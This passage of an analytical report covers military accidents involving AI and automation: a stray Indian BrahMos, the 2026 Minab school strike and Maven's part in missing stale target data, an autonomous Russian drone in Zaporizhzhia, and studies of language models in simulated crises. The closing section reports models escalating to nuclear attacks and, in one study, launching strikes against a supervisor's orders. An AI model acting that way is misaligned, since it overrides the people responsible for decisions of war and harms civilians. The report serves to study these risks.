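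The accident would have been more dangerous during the crisis of February 2019, when Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. India reportedly threatened missile strikes unless Pakistan returned the pilot unharmed. A stray BrahMos at that point would have looked as if India were carrying out its threat. Hassan argues that Pakistan could then have launched its own missiles before the Indian one landed.

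### The same missile in May 2025

India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles during fighting from 7 to 10 May 2025. The EurAsian Times' *Did India "Purposely" Fire BrahMos Missile To Test Pakistan's Defenses?* quotes a retired Pakistani air marshal, Masood Akhtar, who said that India fired four BrahMos missiles in succession in one attack and that the fourth hit a hangar. A BrahMos launched by accident that week would have looked just like the deliberate ones. Even a harmless crash would have been weaker evidence of an accident than in 2022, because missiles fired deliberately also miss when defenders jam or damage them.

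At the height of the fighting, an accidental missile landing in an empty field might have changed very little, since both sides were already retaliating. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, US officials became especially alarmed after a reported Indian strike on Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. If an accidental missile had landed there, Pakistan might have concluded that India was attacking its nuclear command.

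An accident would have been most dangerous just before the first strikes and just after the ceasefire, when a single missile could have started or restarted the fighting. An immediate call from India would also have been most useful at those times, even if Pakistan only half believed it.

### What has changed since

The Stimson Center found that by March 2024 India and Pakistan had not agreed on any new measure for cruise missiles. India had treated the accident as an internal problem, and a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. India also feared that putting cruise missiles under the same rules as ballistic missiles would suggest that its cruise missiles carried nuclear weapons. An older agreement has lasted, however. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reports that a 1988 promise not to attack each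 other's nuclear facilities survived the fighting of May 2025.

The most common proposal is to extend the 2005 agreement to cruise missile tests. Clary supports this but doubts that it would have prevented the 2022 accident. The extension could even make a similar accident more alarming. Pakistani officers were reassured in 2022 because they first mistook the BrahMos for a stray test. If India had been obliged to announce such tests, the officers would have ruled out a test because none had been announced, and an attack would have seemed more likely. The two countries would therefore also need to agree to report any accidental launch immediately, whatever the type of missile.

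Clary also suggests that both countries aim their missiles by default at empty land, such as the Thar desert, and stop using real enemy coordinates in exercises. Crews would need a little longer to prepare for a real attack. But if India had followed this practice in 2022, the missile would probably have come down in the desert, and Pakistan would not have had to guess why it was fired.

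## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Unlike India's stray BrahMos, the missiles apparently hit the building their crews had aimed at, which American target lists still showed as part of a naval base. US forces were using Maven to choose and rank targets, and within days many people blamed AI for the deaths.

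### The morning of the strike

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. According to a reconstruction by the news agency AP, the school's staff then started phoning parents to collect their children, and state media announced at 10.15 that schools were closing nationwide. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10.45. In accounts collected by Airwars (2026), witnesses said the first missile hit between 11.16 and 11.20. The later time is more likely, because several parents describe phone calls from the school after 11.

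A teacher named Nasim Neyestani had started calling parents on her own initiative, and 14 of her 22 pupils got away. She took the other eight to the prayer room, which the school's administrators thought was safer. A missile hit the room and killed all nine.

At least two missiles struck the school and the pharmacy next door, and Iran's education ministry counted three. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires and that neither Israel nor Iran has.

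### How many people died

State media first reported five deaths, and officials raised the figure to 108 by that evening, according to the human rights group Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). Later counts still differ:

| Who reported it | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in different reports | 168, at least 175, or 182 | Up to 168 |
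| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Airwars, October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

The counts by the prosecutor and Airwars are the most reliable, because Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name and its list largely matches the prosecutor's. The figure of 168 seems to have started as a total for everyone killed. Reuters (2026) reported that by mid-March Iranian officials in Geneva were using it for children alone, "mostly girls". The prosecutor's list, however, has 73 boys and 47 girls.

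Even the lowest death count would make the Minab strike one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades. Twenty-five senators wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that it could be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of a base of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, Iran fenced it off, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The school also had a website and a business listing.

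The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries for the Pentagon, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an office responsible for updating it. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites a person familiar with the process who could say only that the school's entry was the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. An automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report.

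In 2019 an analyst noted in a digital intelligence tool that the site seemed to have become a school. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the people who prepared strikes never saw the note. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the entry. Senator Kaine (2026) complained to the Pentagon that these staff had kept revalidating the school as a military target. Careless reviews like these may be worse than none, because they make old information look recently checked.

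CNN reported on 7 July that, shortly before the war, the Pentagon's software for developing targets had repeatedly warned that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date and needed to be verified again. Three sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The commanders wanted targets ready for the start of the war.

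Reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab, or whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Its officers worked out the coordinates from the old DIA data.

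Some of Central Command's staff also expected Maven, which has more than 150 sources of data, to flag old or contradictory intelligence automatically, according to a September Bloomberg investigation summarized by the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Maven evidently did not do this for the Minab strike.

### What investigators found and what unnamed officials say

The Pentagon's investigators have not published anything, and their findings have reached the public only through anonymous sources. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a mid-July CNN report by Cohen, describes a routine damage assessment and a separate, fuller investigation. Analysts finished the first two stages of the assessment within a week, and these pointed to the United States. A general from outside Central Command led the fuller investigation and reportedly submitted a report in April.

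| Claim | Public basis |
|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| The missiles were American | Fragments, video, and testimony by the head of Central Command that the damage "correlated" with a US strike |
| Central Command used outdated DIA data | Preliminary findings, as people briefed on them described them |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | People familiar with the investigation, and a US official who gave AP a similar account |
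| Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | Officials familiar with the investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | CNN's three unnamed sources, whom CNN did not describe as investigators |

The claim about bypassed warnings is the most serious and has the weakest support. If it is true, the commanders were reckless, but the strike would still be a military accident, since nobody has produced evidence that they knew the building was a school. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the strike broke the laws of war whether or not the claim is true, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. An unlawful attack carried out recklessly can be a war crime.

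The claim also doesn't fit well with the one about Maven. If software was already warning that the data was old, staff had less reason to wait for Maven to detect this. The most likely explanation is that different people saw different things. A warning about the data's age also doesn't show what has changed on the ground. If hundreds of entries carry the same warning, a commander in a hurry can easily treat it as a formality.

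### The dispute over people and AI

Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compile target lists. The base was a fixed target, probably on a list that Central Command had built up over decades, and AI mostly helps the US military with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

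The officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave several causes, including excessive trust in Maven. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate the original mistake from the failure to catch it. People made the original mistake when they classified the building as military before Project Maven began in 2017, so no current model can have been its source. The officials' account of software's role in the failure to catch the mistake is plausible. Staff who expect a program to find bad data will assume the data is good when the program flags nothing, which is a form of automation bias.

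Palantir's reply is partly fair, because no program can identify a school that appears in none of its data. But The Washington Post reports that during planning Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Exact coordinates and a ranking make an entry from before 2016 look much more trustworthy, even though neither means that anyone has checked the building recently.

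Nobody has shown that Maven suggested this target. A former senior defence official told the newspaper that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. The Pentagon may not be able to settle the matter either, because a US military spokesperson quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. If it recorded when it used AI, investigators could find out whether targets suggested by AI were wrong more often than others.

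Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which can summarize documents and answer questions about them. Early reports connected Claude with the strike, but there is no public evidence that it processed anything about the school.

### Why speed and volume matter anyway

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The number of mistakes can grow faster than the number of targets, even if no model misidentifies a building.

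Suppose, with invented figures, that one entry in 1,000 in the database is a school or hospital wrongly listed as military, and that reviewers have 500 hours to check a day's targets. With 100 targets, they can spend five hours on each. If they catch 90% of the bad entries, the expected number of mistaken strikes is 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01. With 1,000 targets, they have half an hour for each. If they then catch only half of the bad entries, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is fifty times as many mistaken strikes for ten times as many targets.

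The number of strikes may also affect which sites get hit. Planners who can strike 100 sites in a day will probably choose the ones they know best, but to strike 1,000 they have to include less familiar sites that nobody may have reviewed for years. This may not explain Minab, because the IRGC's navy was a top priority and its base might have been chosen even if planners could strike only a few sites.

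The best objection to blaming the strike on speed is that the Pentagon had weeks to prepare for the first day and years before that to correct the entry. The rush that CNN's sources describe was partly the commanders' choice. But people familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that staff had added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, and that the amount of data could have overwhelmed the analysts.

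Maven also reduces the number of people who see each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 performed as well as one that had more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq, according to CSIS. Those exercises tested quick attacks on fleeting targets, so the comparison applies only loosely to a fixed base. But with a hundredth of the staff, it is less likely that someone will know a building has changed.

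It is unclear how often such mistakes happened in the rest of the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate because Central Command had not investigated any other allegation. The New York Times had found damage to 22 Iranian schools and 17 medical facilities. Cooper and his staff reviewed all 39 cases over a weekend and concluded that only Minab "correlated" with a US strike, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*.

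### Fewer people looking for civilians

The Pentagon had cut most of the jobs meant to prevent such strikes. Cooper confirmed that Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had gone from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that the cut across the Pentagon was about 90% and that nobody from Central Command's team had checked the Minab site.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress ordered in 2022. Wes Bryant, who used to assess civilian harm there, told AP that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected places. One former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts.

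That probably goes too far. The database was already wrong in 2016, well before the cuts, and Bryant says it was common knowledge that the no-strike list was out of date. A full team might have missed the school too. But these employees would have started by asking where the civilians were, and a search for schools in Minab would have turned up this one quickly.

### Using AI to check the intelligence

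Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

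Public information, such as a school's website, is probably the most useful addition because it is independent of the DIA's database. A program that only rereads the database will repeat its mistakes, much as a second Patriot radar could repeat the errors of the first. Some targeting experts want software to compare the database with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. People would still have to investigate the mismatches, because an enemy could exploit the system by falsely listing a missile depot as a civilian site.

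Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a warning can appear in Maven while the entry stays wrong for everyone who uses the database another way. Roughly the same thing happened to the 2019 note. Before the strike, some staff wrongly expected Maven to catch old data. They now have better reason to expect this, and may check less themselves. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also need a rule against striking a target while a warning about it is unresolved. Otherwise they can bypass Maven's warnings as they did the earlier ones.

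Central Command was slow to let others learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said it shared what investigators had heard in interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid mistakes. The DIA usually carries out a third, deeper stage of damage assessment after an important strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one. A US official told CNN that the outside investigation was meant to replace it. The sources suspected that this was damage control. A year earlier, the DIA had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and its director lost his job.

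### Has Washington accepted responsibility?

By mid-October the United States had not admitted fault. On 9 March Trump suggested without evidence that Iran might have hit the school with a Tomahawk. In July he first said, "I don't think it was us", and later allowed that a mistake or old intelligence was possible. Cooper came closest to admitting fault when he testified that the damage "correlated" with a US strike, but he would not say that the United States was to blame.

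Cooper also told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which made the investigation more complex. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran's foreign ministry called this a "baseless fabrication" and the strike a war crime. A base next door would not have made the school a lawful target, but it makes the mistake easier to understand, and Washington could have used it to support an admission.

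According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be withheld until after the congressional elections of 3 November at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. In 2021 the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that a drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians, but that war was ending, so an admission was less damaging.

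### What an accident does to peace during a war

The strike did not start the war, which had begun about an hour and a half earlier, and it is hard to tell whether it made the fighting worse. Le Poidevin (2026) reports that Iran was already attacking targets across the region, and that UN investigators condemned those attacks on 4 March together with the American and Israeli ones. One accident could add little to a conflict already under way, as was also the case in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

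The effect on efforts to end a war could be larger. Iran's team for talks with the United States called itself "Minab 168", and Iran's footballers wore pins with the number at the World Cup. Grief and anger over dead children can make it harder for leaders to compromise, or to win support at home for a compromise. But the strike did not prevent a ceasefire, which the two sides agreed to on 7 April, 38 days later. Iran's leaders may have invoked the deaths simply because doing so was politically useful. Amnesty International accused the authorities of exploiting the victims' families for propaganda, and a resident told AP that families feared punishment for speaking out.

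Washington's silence made this easier. Iran had shut down the internet and kept out most foreign reporters, so with no American account, almost the only version of events came from the Iranian government. An early American admission with an offer of compensation would have given Iranian negotiators something to cite and made it harder to claim that the United States had killed the children on purpose. Iran would still not have been as forgiving as Washington was after Kuwait promptly admitted shooting down three American jets.

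That belief will matter if there is another accident. The ceasefire was shaky from the start, and CBS News reported a US naval blockade and exchanges of fire in May. Another strike like the one in Minab during a lull could have restarted the war. Uncorrected entries on target lists remain there through a ceasefire and are still there when fighting resumes. By August, senior US commanders were warning Hegseth that prolonged large-scale operations against Iran were unsustainable, according to The Washington Post (2026). This gives the US government a practical reason to publish what went wrong, since it will need Iran to believe its explanation the next time a US missile hits the wrong building.

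## An autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia and other failures of uncrewed weapons

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officials say that no pilot was flying the drone and that software on board was choosing what to hit. People could have rechecked the target in the Minab strike at any time before they fired, but once this drone was in the air, the only way to stop it was to shoot it down.

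### What the wreckage showed

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type that looks like a model aeroplane. The New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the debris. They say operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and loaded pictures of the terrain so it could follow landmarks. The operators left the exact aim point to software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks.

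According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kramer's sources say it was "most likely" heading for the propane tanks, so they seem to have inferred the target from the code rather than from a flight record.

Most of the evidence for autonomy has another possible explanation:

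| What investigators report | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | No pilot was steering by radio | The drones were flying to preset coordinates |
| A camera, terrain images and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone analysed images in flight | It used the images only to navigate |
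| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | Software picked the target | Very little, if officials describe the code correctly |

The code is therefore the most important evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian description of it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

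Neither the computer nor the type of drone is strong evidence of autonomy on its own. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road* describes a Molniya that hit a moving car so precisely that a pilot was probably flying it.

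Ukraine's account of the July strike is still probably right. Investigators had already found similar wreckage, and three days before the strike Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in the region.

### How far the "first" label goes

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also attributes the claim of a first to experts and limits it to deaths that Russia inflicted.

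Autonomous drones may have killed soldiers two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says that "there is no connection to the drone at all" and no video, so it is hard to see how anyone could have used the drones to check who died.

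Other deaths of this kind may have gone unnoticed, since a drone that explodes as planned destroys much of the evidence. Ukraine could document the Zaporizhzhia case partly because some of the Russian drones failed to explode and had unencrypted computers.

### Which part was an accident

The operators deliberately sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing its autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. The crash into the wall seems to have been unplanned, so the three victims died in a place the operators had probably not chosen.

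That makes the strike an accident only in a narrow sense. Anyone who tries to blow up propane tanks in a city should expect to kill people, and a drone that worked properly might have killed more. But a drone aimed at an ammunition depot could hit an apartment building in the same way, and those deaths could be entirely unintended.

### How software finds a target, and why nobody can recall it

Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled images. In flight, the network marks regions of each camera picture that resemble something from its training and gives each region a label and a score. The drone's software discards regions with low scores and anything not on its list of targets. It then picks one of the remaining objects by a fixed rule, such as the highest score, and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture.

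Suppose, with invented figures, that the network wrongly identifies something as a propane tank in one picture out of 10,000, and that the camera takes 30 pictures a second. A false target will appear about every five and a half minutes. Engineers can filter out random errors by requiring the object to appear in ten pictures in a row. This helps little if a water tank looks like a propane tank from the camera's angle, because the next picture will be almost identical.

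A drone can also recognize the right object and still hit something on the way to it. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the developers had trained this drone in virtual reality. If their virtual city had fewer tall buildings than Zaporizhzhia, distribution shift may have caused the crash.

A pilot with a video link might have seen the wall, or the people below it, and turned away. A drone with no receiver cannot get an order to turn away or stop. The lack of a radio link also makes the drone attractive to an army, because the enemy has no signal to jam and no pilot to hunt for. Without radio signals, the drone may also escape ordinary drone detectors, Zakharchenko reports, so people on the ground could get less warning.

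The only remaining controls are those the operators set before launch, such as a time limit or a permitted area. An area limit works only while the drone calculates its position correctly. If snow has changed the landmarks it navigates by, the drone may cross the boundary while its computer still places it well inside.

### Drone boats off California

Uncrewed vessels can also receive the wrong commands. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing one out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a US Navy experiment when the uncrewed vessel's engine came on. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when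 asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

In July, two drone boats collided in another Navy test off California. One boat had stalled, and officials were still trying to fix the software when a second boat ran into its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision. Reuters mentions no injuries.

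A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including problems with communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats that collided, and L3Harris supplied control software for some of the vessels in the programme. If each company tests only its own product, it can easily miss faults in how the products work together.

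After the capsizing, the Navy halted the activity for a safety review and added new procedures. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and Reuters did not establish that the company's software was at fault.

The Navy kept buying uncrewed vessels despite these problems. On 29 May, it announced that seven companies would take medium-sized vessels to sea for tests between June and October, and that each company that passed would receive $15 million (U.S. Navy, 2026).

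An uncrewed boat that speeds up by mistake in a Californian harbour is a problem for the coast guard. The Pentagon wants to use swarms of such boats to hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, where a boat with the same fault could ram a Chinese patrol ship. This risk is one reason some people want rules for uncrewed systems that meet at sea.

### What self-driving cars can teach about weapons

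Armed forces publish little about how their AI fails, but American car companies have to report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is on. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, uses these reports to predict how weapons will fail. The first two columns below give the causes of crashes in California in 2023 and the share due to each, and the third adds a rough equivalent for weapons.

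| Cause | Share of crashes | Equivalent in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | Attacking a target that is not there |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A bus drives up to the target during the attack |
| Missed detection | 10% | Hitting a building on the way |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Detecting the building but taking an unsafe path around it |

In a typical false detection, the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle behind hits it. Shadows or low sun may be the cause, but nobody knows for certain. Cummings may be overcounting these cases. About 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so some of the 50% would probably have happened anyway.

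The best-known case of an unexpected action happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath, where the car had no sensors. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Its camera had detected a person and its accelerometers had registered a collision, but the software did not combine the two to determine that the car had hit a person. A drone's software could similarly treat a yard as empty when the people in it have just walked behind a wall.

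Developers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes, which caused 17% of the crashes. The more common failures appeared once the cars were on real streets. Cummings concludes that armed forces should build physical test ranges rather than rely on simulation, which includes only the problems someone anticipated.

The crash in Zaporizhzhia seems to have resulted from a missed detection or a planning mistake, so a few test flights around an empty tower block might have revealed the fault. Ukrainian officials describe the attacks as Russian tests that began in May. If so, Russia is finding its drones' faults through real-world testing, as Cummings recommends, but is doing so over an inhabited city.

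Cummings's warnings about generative AI in weapons are weaker because they rely on studies of GPT-4 and other models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The argument for physical testing doesn't depend on those studies.

Physical tests have limits too. If a drone fails on one flight in 100, the probability of 300 test flights without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A perfect record over 300 flights is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launches up to ten Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia. At ten a day, a 1% failure rate would mean one failure every ten days on average.

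### If such a drone crossed a border

Zaporizhzhia is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest NATO country, too far for a Molniya to reach. Larger drones have crossed borders several times during the war. On 10 March 2022, a Soviet-era Tu-141 drone flew over Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, Croatia, without hurting anyone. Croatian officials said it had carried a bomb. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it.

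In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night, and Polish and allied jets shot down several. Russia said it had not meant to attack anything in Poland. Belarus said that jamming had thrown the drones off course and that it had warned Poland while they were in the air. President Trump suggested it could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected that. Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies but did not strike back. Nobody had died, and governments tend to stay calmer when the only losses are machines, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames also found.

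An autonomous drone that strayed in the same way would be more dangerous. A remotely piloted drone that loses its link and goes off course will often just crash, but a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia could keep searching for propane tanks and might find some at a petrol station in Poland.

A drone's owner might also not know that it had strayed. Belarus was able to warn Poland of approaching drones because it was tracking them. A government whose drones transmit nothing may first hear of an accident from the country they hit, and by then any denial will look like a cover-up, as Iran's did after it shot down Flight 752.

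The number of weapons that cross a border would also be a worse guide to intention. Pakistani officers had some reason to think the BrahMos was an accident because only one arrived. In 2025, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, inferred intent from a larger number, saying that one or two drones might malfunction but not 19. This is sensible if drones fail independently. But if every drone in a group carries the same software and terrain images, a single error could send all of them over the border.

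### Proving that a strike was a malfunction

Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it easier for a government to deny an unlawful attack. Without those records, a government would also have little evidence to show that a real accident was an accident.

The best evidence would be in the drone. If its memory held a route that ended inside Ukraine, investigators could compare that route with radar tracks and with the drone's estimates of its position. A growing gap between the estimates and the tracks would point to a navigation failure. If the camera images survived, engineers could rerun the recovered software on them to see whether it repeated the mistake. None of this would be conclusive, since a government planning a deniable attack might load a false route.

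Radar tracks from other countries are harder to fake. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and many people at first suspected Russia. Within a day, Polish and NATO leaders concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and President Biden cited its trajectory. A track can show where a weapon came from, but not why it went off course.

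Encryption makes the problem worse because the country that was hit cannot read the computer in the wreckage. Armies have good reason to encrypt a drone's computer. The owner could clear itself by handing over the key, but that would let a rival study its targeting software. Instead, it could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each flight plan before launch. This short code is computed from the file and would no longer match if anyone changed the file. After an accident, the owner could release that one plan and show that it was the original. But this would not prove that the drone was carrying that plan, and few governments would take the trouble during a war.

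A quick warning may do more good than proof that a stray drone was an accident. A government that reports the drone, gives its likely course and asks its neighbour to shoot it down is helping to defeat its own weapon, which it would be unlikely to do in a real attack. The government has to know where the drone is to give such a warning, so engineers could fit a beacon that starts transmitting after a set flight time, since a clock keeps working when navigation has failed. The beacon would need no receiver, so an enemy could not use it to take control of the drone.

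## Language models in simulated international crises

When a stray missile or drone lands in a country, its government has to work out what happened, and staff may soon ask a language model such as the one in Maven for help. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the worry that military planners will rely on "brittle" AI recommendations that they cannot inspect. Since 2024, researchers have studied the problem by having models make decisions in simulated crises. The models often choose force, but the rate depends so heavily on the test's design that no single figure can predict what would happen in a real headquarters.

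### Eight invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run an invented nation in a 14-day simulation. Some nations wanted to overturn the existing world order. Every day, each nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and could also send messages. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, ten times each, from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

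The researchers scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for routine business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that could have predicted these jumps.

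The score can mislead because it adds up actions, so a nation can score higher just by taking more of them. In the calm world, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although none of GPT-4's actions were violent and 2.6% of Llama-2-Chat's were. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per run in the calm world, or about 0.2% of the roughly 570 actions its eight nations took. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, justified one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." About 7% of its actions in the calm world were nuclear attacks.

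These results would apply directly only if a government let a model act without review. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now old. But the problem remained in a 2025 study of 12 later models by Xu and colleagues, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarize in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Stronger reasoning did not help, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

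### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied its instructions and its temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
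| Add 50 words of advice about escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to write about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to write about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks. There had been about six in the ten unmodified runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

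That conclusion is too strong for ten runs per change on one small model. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a lower score could mean better judgement or just passivity. If 50 words can make a model more cautious, a commander could probably use a similarly short text to make it more aggressive.

### Nuclear games between leading models

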